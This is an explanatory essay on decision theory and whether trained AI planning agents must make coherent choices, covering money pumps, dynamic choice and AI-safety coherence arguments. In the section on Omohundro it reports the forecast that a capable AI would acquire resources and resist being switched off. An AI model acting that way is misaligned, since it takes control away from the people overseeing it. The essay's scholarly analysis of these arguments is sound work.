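# Whether Trained AI Planning Agents Must Make Coherent Choices Over Time

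## Choices in sequence and agents that learn to plan

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Its standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns each possible outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have defended this account partly by arguing that many agents who depart from it will make a series of choices that leads to a loss they could foresee.

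Writers on AI safety used this to forecast that advanced AI systems, if they will not accept avoidable losses, will behave like expected-utility maximisers and so are likely to gather power and resources and to resist shutdown. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the idea to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and thinks it rests on a mistake. Part of the difficulty is that present AI systems learn their behaviour in training, not from a written list of preferences, and it is far from obvious that conditions worked out for deliberating people apply to them.

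### Prospects and the four axioms

A final outcome is a description of how things end up that includes everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Ten dollars for sure is a prospect, and so is a coin flip for twenty. Expected utility theory is based mainly on four axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences between prospects.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still cannot when a dollar comes with the egg, violates it.
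- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair, but who prefers three lumps to one, violates it.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is identical. Someone who takes 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, yet takes a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, violates it.
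- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death whatever for the second bar, violates it.

The egg example is Thornley's. The sugar and candy examples come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of all four axioms. In this report, an agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy all four.

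The agent in the egg case has a preferential gap between the two options, which means that it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. If it were indifferent, any improvement to one option, even a single dollar, would make it prefer that option.

Every axiom is open to dispute as an account of good sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes that many people would refuse any gamble that put their life against $10. Yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, so perhaps they accept continuity without noticing. Independence is harder to defend that way. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put the 3,000 and 4,000 choices to 95 respondents, in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. In the first choice, 80% took the sure 3,000. In the second, 65% took the 20%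 chance of 4,000. The choices were hypothetical, but more than half of the respondents gave a pair of answers that no expected-utility maximiser could give. Write u for utility and set u(0) = 0. The first answer requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000), or u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

### What a representation theorem establishes

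A representation theorem connects conditions on preferences with numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. By their theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks prospects by expected utility:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where prospect X gives outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on.

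The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a holiday example to show where utilities come from. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but your preferences fix everything else. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well.

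An agent that satisfies the axioms need not calculate any utilities; it only has to have the preferences it would have if it did. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also contains nothing about losses or exploitation, as Thornley insists. Showing that agents who violate the axioms come to harm requires a separate argument with its own premises, and those arguments are about choices in sequence.

### One tree and four ways through it

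A decision tree is a diagram of choice points, chance events and final outcomes in the order they occur. EconPort, an economics teaching site, has a two-stage lottery problem. In the first stage, the player has a 0.75 probability of getting nothing and the game ending immediately, and a 0.25 probability of going on to a choice. Adding a choice before the first stage turns the problem into a useful decision tree.

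Suppose an agent holds a ticket for a lottery with two draws. The ticket survives the first draw with probability 0.25 and otherwise becomes worthless. If it survives, it pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 in the second draw. Between the draws, the organiser offers to buy a surviving ticket for 3,000 in cash. Before the first draw, the organiser also offers to seal the ticket for a fee of 10, which would prevent the agent from selling it. The agent knows all of this from the beginning.

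The agent has three plans. Leaving the ticket unsealed and holding it gives a 0.20 chance of 4,000. Sealing it gives the same chance but costs 10 whatever happens. Leaving it unsealed and selling it gives a 0.25 chance of 3,000. An agent with the majority preferences from Kahneman and Tversky, facing a fee too small to change them, initially ranks holding first, sealing second and selling last. But if the ticket survives, the agent must choose between 3,000 for sure and a 0.8 chance of 4,000, and it prefers to sell.

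A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one. It declines the seal because accepting would leave it with the same ticket and 10 less, and it sells the ticket when offered the cash.

A naive chooser looks at the whole tree and starts on the plan that seems best, without considering whether it will follow through. It declines the seal, intending to hold the ticket, and then sells when offered cash. On this tree it acts just as the myopic chooser does, but only the naive chooser would pay for a ticket that was worthless unless its holder later decided to sell it.

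A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the last choice. It predicts that it will sell a surviving ticket, so it treats an unsealed ticket as a 0.25 chance of 3,000. It prefers the sealed ticket to that chance, so it pays the 10.

A resolute chooser plans to hold the ticket and keeps to that plan. It turns down the 3,000, although it would take the money if it faced the choice without an earlier plan.

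| Chooser | Before the first draw | If the ticket survives | Prospect, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | declines the seal | sells | 0.25 chance of 3,000 |
| Naive | declines, meaning to hold | sells | 0.25 chance of 3,000 |
| Sophisticated | pays 10 for the seal | has no choice left | 0.20 chance of 4,000, less 10 |
| Resolute | declines, meaning to hold | holds | 0.20 chance of 4,000 |

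Only the resolute chooser gets the prospect the agent ranked highest at the start. A coherent agent would never face the problem, since if it preferred selling after the first draw, it would already have preferred the plan of selling before the draw took place. This property is called dynamic consistency, which means that the plan an agent prefers at the start is still the one it prefers when the later steps arrive. The economist Peter Hammond argued that only agents who maximise expected utility and update their beliefs in the standard way can count on carrying out whatever plan looks best at the outset. His critics include people who would give up independence and people who would give up completeness or transitivity, and they disagree about where he goes wrong.

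The resolute chooser succeeds by violating Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. An agent with a surviving ticket can still reach 3,000 or the second draw. Its earlier intention to hold belongs to a part of the tree it has already passed, so on this principle the intention should not count. The sophisticated chooser reasons this way when it predicts that it will sell, while the resolute chooser follows its earlier plan. Gustafsson assumes the principle through most of his book and addresses its critics only towards the end, though much depends on whether the assumption is justified.

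The sophisticated chooser has paid 10 for a ticket it could have kept for nothing by refusing the cash. A money pump is a series of trades, known to the agent in advance, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. The ticket game is a small money pump with the same structure as the one Gustafsson builds against violations of independence. The agent must know the trades in advance because losing to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that anything is wrong with your preferences.

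The counterpart for probabilities is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It will regard 60 as a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays 100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both bets takes 120 and pays back 100 whatever the weather. As Thornley points out, Dutch books constrain only beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities may still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An agent is exploitable if the structure of its preferences or its probabilities leaves it open to either kind of trap.

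The stock example in this literature is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and sail home, knows that their song will make him want to stay, and has his crew tie him to the mast. The important difference from the ticket holder is that the song changes what Ulysses wants, while the ticket holder's ranking of prospects stays the same and only the odds it faces change. Sources disagree on how to classify him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the Ulysses at the mast as sophisticated. *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) describes him as resolute, because he imposes his first preferences on his later self, and suggests that a sophisticated Ulysses would have gone home by another route. Like the seal, the mast prevents the later choice from coming up. Ulysses accepts discomfort to achieve this, which makes his choice sophisticated under the definitions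 above.

Hey and Panaccione also tried to find out which type real people are. Subjects in Rome worked through 27 problems, each with 40 euros to divide between two options of known probability. A random draw selected one option, the subject divided the money on it between two more, and a second draw selected one of those. Subjects were paid for one problem, chosen at random. The analysis classified most subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and rather few as naive or myopic. These proportions deserve some caution because the classification depends on a particular model of how people weigh probabilities and value money. Still, most subjects were not classified as sophisticated, the type economists usually assume.

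### Where a trained agent's later choices come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an agent as something, usually a person, "capable of deliberation and action". Trained systems act, but not all of them deliberate, and the four ways of choosing fit some of them better than others. Here, a planning agent is a trained system that picks actions based on what it expects them to lead to over several steps. Systems can represent this expectation in quite different places.

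The first case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning on whole-episode reward. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and is adjusted to make the more rewarding behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might reach. When training scores the total over an entire game or task, it shapes early and late moves together, and the agent's later choices come from the same rule as its earlier ones. If the agent faces the organiser with a surviving ticket, training has already given it a response. It need not remember a plan or predict its own next move, though a large enough network may have learned to do something similar internally. The agent can treat a surviving ticket differently according to what it did earlier if it sees the history, but not if it sees only the present state.

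A planner that searches with a learned value function works differently. A familiar example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores possible continuations. Where it stops exploring, it uses a value function, learned from earlier play, to estimate how well things will turn out from that position. It searches again before each later move, so it is not committed to the line of play that an earlier search favored. Each search models AlphaZero's own future moves as ones that score well by the same estimates. This makes AlphaZero fairly similar to the sophisticated chooser, except that it looks only so far ahead.

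Language-model agents can put their plans into words. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides at every step whether to write a new plan or continue with the old one. The current plan stays in the model's context, the text it reads before producing its next output, and each action depends on both that plan and the latest observation. A single model decides whether to plan, writes the plans and chooses the actions in one stream of text. The researchers first trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 example runs of Crafter, a grid-based survival game loosely modelled on Minecraft. A larger model had produced the runs, writing a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. The researchers then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for plan length.

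Here the agent's later choices depend partly on a written plan, which someone else can write. After reinforcement learning, the agent could follow plans written by people, and with them it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it had not managed alone. In tests of a larger model without extra training, planning at every step worked worse than planning at some intermediate rate. The researchers attribute this to the tendency of an agent that keeps replanning to backtrack and switch back and forth between subgoals.

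An agent like this looks resolute while it keeps its plan, and naive when it writes a new one without regard for the old. These labels describe its behavior, which is not enough to conclude that the model has a settled attitude to its commitments. The categories of agent also overlap. Paglieri and colleagues trained their language model on the reward from whole episodes, so it is also a policy.

### Three senses of "bound"

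Whether the axioms bind such agents is really three questions, and people on different sides of the debate have often been answering different ones.

An axiom might bind an agent in the sense that violating it is irrational, which is the sense Gustafsson considers. He holds that if preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in all situations. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the agent will ever meet an exploiter. He also says that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that orderly preferences are useful.

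An axiom might also bind an agent in the sense that training is likely to make the agent satisfy it. Thornley's essay is about this prediction. He says that philosophers usually conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while people in AI safety usually conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Whether the prediction holds depends heavily on how often the agent encounters exploiters and whether it has an easier way to avoid them than satisfying the axiom.

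The remaining possibility is that an agent must satisfy the axiom, at least roughly, to count as having preferences. On what economists call the revealed preference view, a preference is just a disposition to choose, so an agent satisfies completeness automatically because it always picks something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and on that view completeness can fail. An observer of a trained agent often has little evidence besides its choices, and representation theorems may offer a way to infer beliefs and desires from choices, but only for agents that satisfy the axioms.

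A problem with this third sense is that an observer can make almost any pattern of choices satisfy the axioms by describing the outcomes more finely. For example, winning nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 may be worse than merely winning nothing. If the two are listed as separate outcomes, the majority answers in Kahneman and Tversky no longer violate independence. An observer who redescribes outcomes whenever it is convenient will never find a violation, so the axioms rule nothing out. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This is reasonable, but it makes a step that looked purely descriptive depend on a judgment about rationality.

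A delivery robot might prefer route A to route B, B to C, and C to A, and work from a depot that only ever offers it A or B. Its preferences are irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but nothing in its work would train it out of the cycle, because it never has to choose between C and another route.

Five views are in play about trained planning agents.

- Capable agents must be coherent, because an agent that violates the axioms leaves itself open to paying for what it could have kept free, and a capable agent will not go on doing that.
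- Agents may follow whole plans, as Edward McClennen and Mark Machina held in defending theories without independence, so that an agent which sticks to the plan it judged best need not lose anything by violating that axiom.
- Incomplete preferences are safe from exploitation, according to Thornley, provided the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down.
- Exploitability predicts little about AI behaviour: Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to acting like an expected-utility maximiser, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that expected utility theory is only weakly informative about what AI systems will do.
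- Language models cannot be coherent, because a system that learned to predict the next word is estimating which words are likely to follow, and answers of that origin will not reliably fit the axioms of probability or of preference.

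## The case that capable agents must be coherent

The view that capable agents must be coherent goes back to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. Omohundro held that any system able to examine and rewrite itself would converge on the expected-utility maximiser described in von Neumann's economics. In a talk that September, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he said that the usual argument for this conclusion was hard to apply to AI, because von Neumann, Savage and their successors started from axioms that the reader had to accept, and there is no obvious reason why an AI produced by a complicated process should obey them. He thought it more convincing to show that an agent that breaks the axioms is worse off as a result.

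### Costs in place of axioms

Omohundro defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. An agent that prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it likes better. Dutch books are the vulnerabilities that involve chance. Omohundro concluded that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. He used this result to argue that even a machine built only to play chess would try to acquire resources and resist being unplugged, behaviour that worries people in AI safety. His reason was that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the agent has been switched off.

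Omohundro did not think that ordinary pressures would remove every vulnerability. A male bird once mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Birds did not evolve among shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. It makes animals rational only in the situations that occur. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, he made the same point about markets, where competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that inspects its own design can look for every weakness it might have, and it has a reason to remove them all if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

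Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument further, and Bales credits the two of them with inspiring the version he rejects. Yudkowsky's introductory essay on Arbital, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, includes an example in which nobody exploits the agent. A hospital administrator has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives with the same money. So if no reallocation of the budget would save more lives, his choices must fit a single price for a life, even if he never thought of one. This leaves aside options that cost more than he has left.

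The same reasoning applies if he values some lives more than others. Suppose he gives up eight old people to save two children in one decision, then gives up two children to save four old people in another. Together, the two decisions lose four old people and save no additional children. In one respect, this seems to me the most realistic of the early arguments, because real agents run short of resources far more often than they meet a swindler.

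However, this argument assumes the agent already wants more of each good thing, and it covers only trade-offs between known quantities, so it gives little guidance on how the agent should treat risk.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI is also more modest than Omohundro's. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if people can't see any way in which a powerful system defeats its own ends, it will look to them as if it has consistent utilities, even if it is wasteful in ways they can't notice. He could be right about this, and the apparent utilities could still be a poor guide to what the system will do in new situations. Someone who has only seen the delivery robot choose route A over route B will take it for a coherent agent, and may be surprised by what it chooses when route C opens.

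Yudkowsky's essay offers what he calls intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not a proof, and several of them work only on agents that don't look ahead.

### A pump that foresight does not stop

Suppose the delivery robot, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, holds a permit for route A. The permit office will offer to exchange A for C, then C for B, and finally, for a small fee, B for A. The fee is small enough that the robot would rather pay it and have A than keep B. A myopic robot accepts all three offers and ends up with the permit it started with, having paid the fee.

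A sophisticated robot that knows the schedule of offers avoids this loss. It foresees that it would accept the last offer, so trading C for B would leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it would stop at C. Its first choice is therefore between A and C, and it takes C. It ends up with a permit it prefers to its original one and has paid nothing.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that an exploiter can get around this defence by repeating any offer the agent refuses, for three rounds in all. The robot would accept any offer made in the last round. Reasoning back from there, it finds that accepting the first offer leads to A minus the fee and refusing it leads to B, so it accepts and goes on to make all three trades.

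The problem is the prediction that refusing leads to B, which holds only if the robot can trust itself to choose well after refusing. If accepting is the rational choice, a robot that has refused has just acted irrationally, so it has some reason to doubt that it will choose well from then on.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed the difficulty by changing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the robot again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the game. The office first asks for the fee in return only for ending the offers. If the robot refuses, it may exchange A for B. If it refuses that too, it may exchange A for C. The table shows the reasoning backward from the last offer.

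| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: exchange A for C | C | A | accepts, since it prefers C to A |
| Middle: exchange A for B | B | C, by the row above | accepts, since it prefers B to C |
| Opening: pay the fee and keep A | A less the fee | B, by the row above | pays, since it prefers A less the fee to B |

Because the robot looks ahead, it pays to keep a permit it could have kept for free by refusing three times. A myopic robot would see no point in the first offer and turn it down.

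At every point in this game, the choice that backward reasoning recommends also ends the game. The proof can therefore use a much weaker assumption about future rationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that, at points an agent can reach without having chosen irrationally, it stays rational and trusts itself to be rational at other such points. They need no assumption about what it would do after an irrational choice. Suppose the robot could rationally refuse to pay the fee. It would then still be rational, and still trust itself, when offered B. If it could rationally refuse B too, it would expect to take C at the end. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, and it would take B. Since it prefers A less the fee to B, refusing to pay the fee would also be irrational.

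The loss can also be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series in which the agent can have A for $1,000,000.02, or wait and have B for a cent less, or wait again and have C for a cent less than that, and so on around the cycle until A is free. The agent prefers each offer to the next, so it takes the first. This version assumes that the agent will pay an extra cent for the option it prefers however much it is already paying, which is hard to believe of an agent with a limited budget, but the basic pump doesn't need this assumption.

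One objection is that the robot never had the option of keeping A for free, because at the start it cannot make its later self refuse C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that paying is the sensible choice at that point, but he criticizes the preferences that made it sensible, since a coherent robot could have relied on its later self to refuse C.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule he calls self-regulation. Roughly, an agent following it avoids, where it can, any choice that may lead to a final prospect it would not pick from a list of them all. The robot would not pick A less the fee from such a list, since plain A is also on it, so under the rule it refuses the opening offer. Gustafsson replies that refusing is still irrational, by the proof above. He also builds a pump that the rule does not prevent. The agent holds a lottery with equal chances of A, B and C. After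 the draw, it would pay a double fee to exchange its prize for the one it prefers, swapping A for C, B for A, or C for B. Seen from the start, these exchanges leave it with the same lottery less a double fee. The agent therefore accepts an offer to pay a single fee at the start and have no exchanges, because in this case every option open to it involves paying something.

### Paying to tie one's own hands

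The money pump for independence applies to agents whose preferences contain no cycle. The ticket game is a small example, and its first draw links the ticket holder's two conflicting preferences. The holder has a 25% chance of surviving that draw, which turns an 80% chance of 4,000 into a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20) and a sure 3,000 into a 25% chance.

The sophisticated ticket holder pays 10 for the seal because it foresees that it would sell a surviving ticket. The table compares buying the seal with refusing it and later refusing the cash.

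| What happens | Probability | Refuse both offers | Pay for the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket fails in the first draw | 0.75 | 0 | −10 |
| It survives and wins | 0.20 | 4,000 | 3,990 |
| It survives and loses | 0.05 | 0 | −10 |

The sealed ticket is worse by 10 in every row. A cautious agent cannot justify the payment as insurance, because it does not help in any outcome.

Yudkowsky's money pump against similar preferences shows why the order of offers matters. A switch selects between $1 million for sure and a 90% chance of $5 million, and a coin flip decides whether the agent gets to play at all. Before the flip, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If it gets to play, it pays another penny to move the switch back. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second payment and leave the switch alone. Gustafsson's version starts the agent on the gamble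 it will later want to abandon, so looking ahead gives it a reason to pay.

By itself, this pump works only against agents whose preference reverses when a common chance of something else is added to both options. The independence axiom also rules out preferring X to Y while being indifferent between a chance of X and the same chance of Y. Gustafsson handles this case by making X slightly worse, but still preferred to Y. A chance of the worsened X is worse than the same chance of the original, and so worse than the same chance of Y. The agent's preference therefore reverses, and the pump applies. This step assumes transitivity and the principle that making a prize worse makes a chance of it worse. To rule out a preferential gap between the two lotteries, Gustafsson also needs completeness.

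The most famous case against independence, from the economist Maurice Allais, needs a different money pump. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a fair coin decides whether such a person gets the 11% chance of $1 million or the three-way lottery. If they get the 11% chance, they would pay $2 to switch to the 10% chance of $5 million, and if they get the three-way lottery, they would pay $2 to switch to the sure $1 million.

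Without any switching, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Switching leaves these odds unchanged and costs the person $2. So if someone offers, before the coin flip, to take $1 and allow no switches, a person who looks ahead will accept. It is hard to resist this conclusion by appealing to caution, because the person's only choice at the start is between paying $1 and paying $2 for the same odds.

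### Hammond's route without an exploiter

Peter Hammond reached independence without mentioning fees. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, asked what an agent's behaviour must be like across decision trees in general if only consequences guide it. His conditions come to this:

- The agent has some way of behaving in every finite tree.
- In the later part of a tree, it behaves as it would if that part were the whole tree.
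- The prospects its behaviour can lead to depend only on which prospects the tree makes available, whatever the order of choices and chance events.

To derive independence, take any X, Y and Z and any probability p above zero. In one tree, a chance event gives the agent a choice between X and Y with probability p, and Z otherwise. In another tree, the agent chooses at once between two lotteries, one giving X with probability p and the other giving Y with probability p, with both giving Z otherwise. Both trees offer the same two prospects, so by the last condition the agent must end up with the same one in each. By the middle condition, its choice between X and Y after the chance event must match the choice it would make if it faced only X and Y from the start. So the agent takes X over Y exactly when it takes the lottery with X over the lottery with Y.

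Cyclic preferences also fail. Suppose an agent with the robot's preferences would choose A from a plain list of A, B and C. In a tree where it must first decide between taking B and going on to a choice between A and C, it can never end up with A, because it would take C if it went on. Yet the tree offers the same three options as the list. Whichever option the agent picks from the list, there is a tree like this in which it cannot end up with that option.

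Hammond derived from these conditions a complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence. Adding a continuity condition yields expected-utility maximisation. Hammond later argued that an agent's rankings must meet the same three requirements if its behaviour in every finite tree is to make sense as avoiding consequences it could predict it would regret.

The ticket holder can meet either condition alone without being coherent. A sophisticated ticket holder treats the later part of the tree as if it were the whole tree, but reaches different prospects when the order of choice and chance changes. A resolute one reaches the same prospect in either order, but does so by treating the later choice differently from a fresh one. Only a coherent agent can meet both conditions, so an opponent will ask why anyone should accept both.

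The philosopher Johanna Thoma pursues that question. She argues that reasoning backward makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get the best of what is still available, while Hammond's condition about the shape of the tree makes sense if the agent aims to do well as judged by the prospects available at the start. For the ticket holder, these aims conflict. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers that the ticket holder is to blame for the conflict, since the two aims never conflict for a coherent agent. This reply persuades only someone who already finds both aims compelling. His own money pumps are stronger than Hammond's argument on this point because they replace Hammond's condition with a weaker one, that an agent should not knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free.

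### What the arguments assume

The pumps for cycles and for independence share the following premises.

- Foresight: the agent knows the whole tree and reasons backward through it.
- Fixed preferences: the agent's ranking of prospects does not change during the game. Several critics object that people may change their minds. Gustafsson replies that an agent which must change its preferences to escape has conceded the point.
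- Decision-Tree Separability: without this premise, the agent could plan to refuse every offer and then do so, as a resolute chooser would.
- A margin: if the agent prefers one thing to another, it would give up at least a little of something it cares about to get it. The payment need not be in money.
- No paying for nothing: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
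- One possible case is enough: the trees need only be possible, however unlikely the agent is to meet them.

The Upfront Money Pump and the pump against reversals do not rely on completeness. The argument for the full independence axiom and Gustafsson's argument for transitivity where indifference is involved both do, so the whole case depends on a separate money pump for completeness. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

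Trained agents meet some of these premises more easily than people do. A policy whose only input is the current state satisfies separability automatically, and AlphaZero comes close because it runs a fresh search before every move. A system whose training has ended keeps the same learned parameters from one offer to the next, although a language-model agent may respond differently as the text in its context grows. Foresight is less certain, since a policy may never represent the tree. But training on whole games can have much the same effect as foresight, because it shapes early and late moves together.

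### From "irrational" to "trained away"

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that incoherent preferences are irrational. To predict that AI agents will be coherent, we also need some process that removes those preferences. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, points out that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

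Levine (2026) restates the argument in terms of selection in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. He observes that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to make a cycle of trades and end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. He adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, explicitly builds in an objective through its reward. However, he cautions that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in settings unlike those it trained in, and that the classical theory assumes unlimited computation, which no real agent has.

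In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace concludes that agents face some pressure to become coherent, but that it may be too weak to matter much of the time. To repair itself, an agent must first be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among many preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must also lead the agent to become coherent, rather than to decide that because each trade was good, the total must be too. Finally, the agent must be able to change its own preferences.

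The best reply for a defender of the view is that training makes most of the conditions on this list unnecessary. No one has to identify the inconsistency or want to remove it. If a pattern of choice loses reward, reinforcement learning makes it less likely by directly changing the parameters that produce the agent's behaviour. Only the chance of loss is still necessary. An inconsistency has to reduce reward in situations that come up during training, or in situations similar enough for the effects of training to generalise.

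On this point, training is more like evolution than like Omohundro's self-inspecting machine. An agent that has never encountered anything like the permit office may keep its cycle, just as the bird kept its tendency to attack bumpers. Omohundro's argument is stronger for a system that searches its own design for weaknesses and can repair what it finds, but the forecast then depends on how thoroughly the system searches and how much effort each repair takes.

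Training can also stop the loss without changing the preference that caused it. Suppose developers train an agent on the ticket game, with money as the reward. Holding the ticket earns 800 on average, paying for the seal earns 790, and selling earns 750, so training favours refusing the seal and then refusing the cash. If the agent never faces a direct choice between 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 during training, it may still take the 3,000 when offered that choice. It would then avoid the fee but still violate independence.

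## The case that agents may follow whole plans

An agent that learns in training to refuse the seal and then refuse the cash behaves like the resolute ticket holder. Around 1990, Edward McClennen and Mark Machina defended this kind of behaviour in people. They argued that an agent may compare whole plans at the start, choose the best and keep to it, and so need not satisfy Decision-Tree Separability.

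*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for giving up expected utility theory, points out that Hammond's derivation of independence requires both dynamic consistency and separability. An agent that always carries out its plan can violate separability and still avoid the money pump. The essay originally said that sophisticated choosers could avoid it too, but after Thornley objected, its author added a note conceding that they can end up paying for what they could have kept.

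### Refusing the 3,000

In the ticket game, the resolute holder acts against the preference it would have in a fresh choice only once, when it refuses the 3,000 for a surviving ticket. Since it never pays for the seal, it ends up 10 richer than the sophisticated holder whatever happens. Resolve lets the agent carry out the plan it ranked first, but that plan does not beat selling in every outcome. On average, in 20 plays out of 100 the resolute holder gets 4,000 where a seller would get 3,000, and in another 5 it gets nothing where a seller would get 3,000.

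The ticket holder also has the advantage of a plan it ranks first. The delivery robot has no such plan because its preferences form a cycle, so for every permit there is another it prefers. The robot could resolve to keep A and refuse every offer, but its ranking gives it no reason to pick that plan over the one that ends with C.

McClennen's resolute chooser foresees that its later evaluation will go against its plan, but it acts on its first evaluation and follows the plan anyway. *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a literature review by Lotito, applies this to an example of Hammond's. A man most wants to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is to abstain and his last is to become an addict, but once he has started he will want to continue. A naive chooser becomes an addict, a sophisticated one abstains, and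 a resolute one takes the drug and then stops.

Like Ulysses, the addict will come to want something else, so he will find it much harder than the ticket holder to keep to his plan. Few people would advise a friend to rely on resolve in his position. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game. If they don't cooperate, they arrive at sophisticated choice. He thinks they can cooperate because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

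### Risks the agent has already run

Machina's defence relies less on willpower. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that a risk an agent has borne may still matter to what it should choose next, even though the risk did not come about. The risk is gone in the sense that the agent has consumed it, like a meal, and what someone has already eaten can reasonably affect what they order next.

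Let V be the function by which the ticket holder ranks whole prospects. Someone who assumes separability will have it compare V(3,000 for sure) with V(0.8 chance of 4,000) when the organiser makes the offer. On Machina's view, it should put back the 75% risk it has just run, and compare V(0.25 chance of 3,000) with V(0.20 chance of 4,000). It then prefers to hold. More generally, suppose the agent had a probability p of reaching this choice point and would otherwise have received Z. It now prefers X to Y exactly when

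V(X with probability p, otherwise Z) > V(Y with probability p, otherwise Z).

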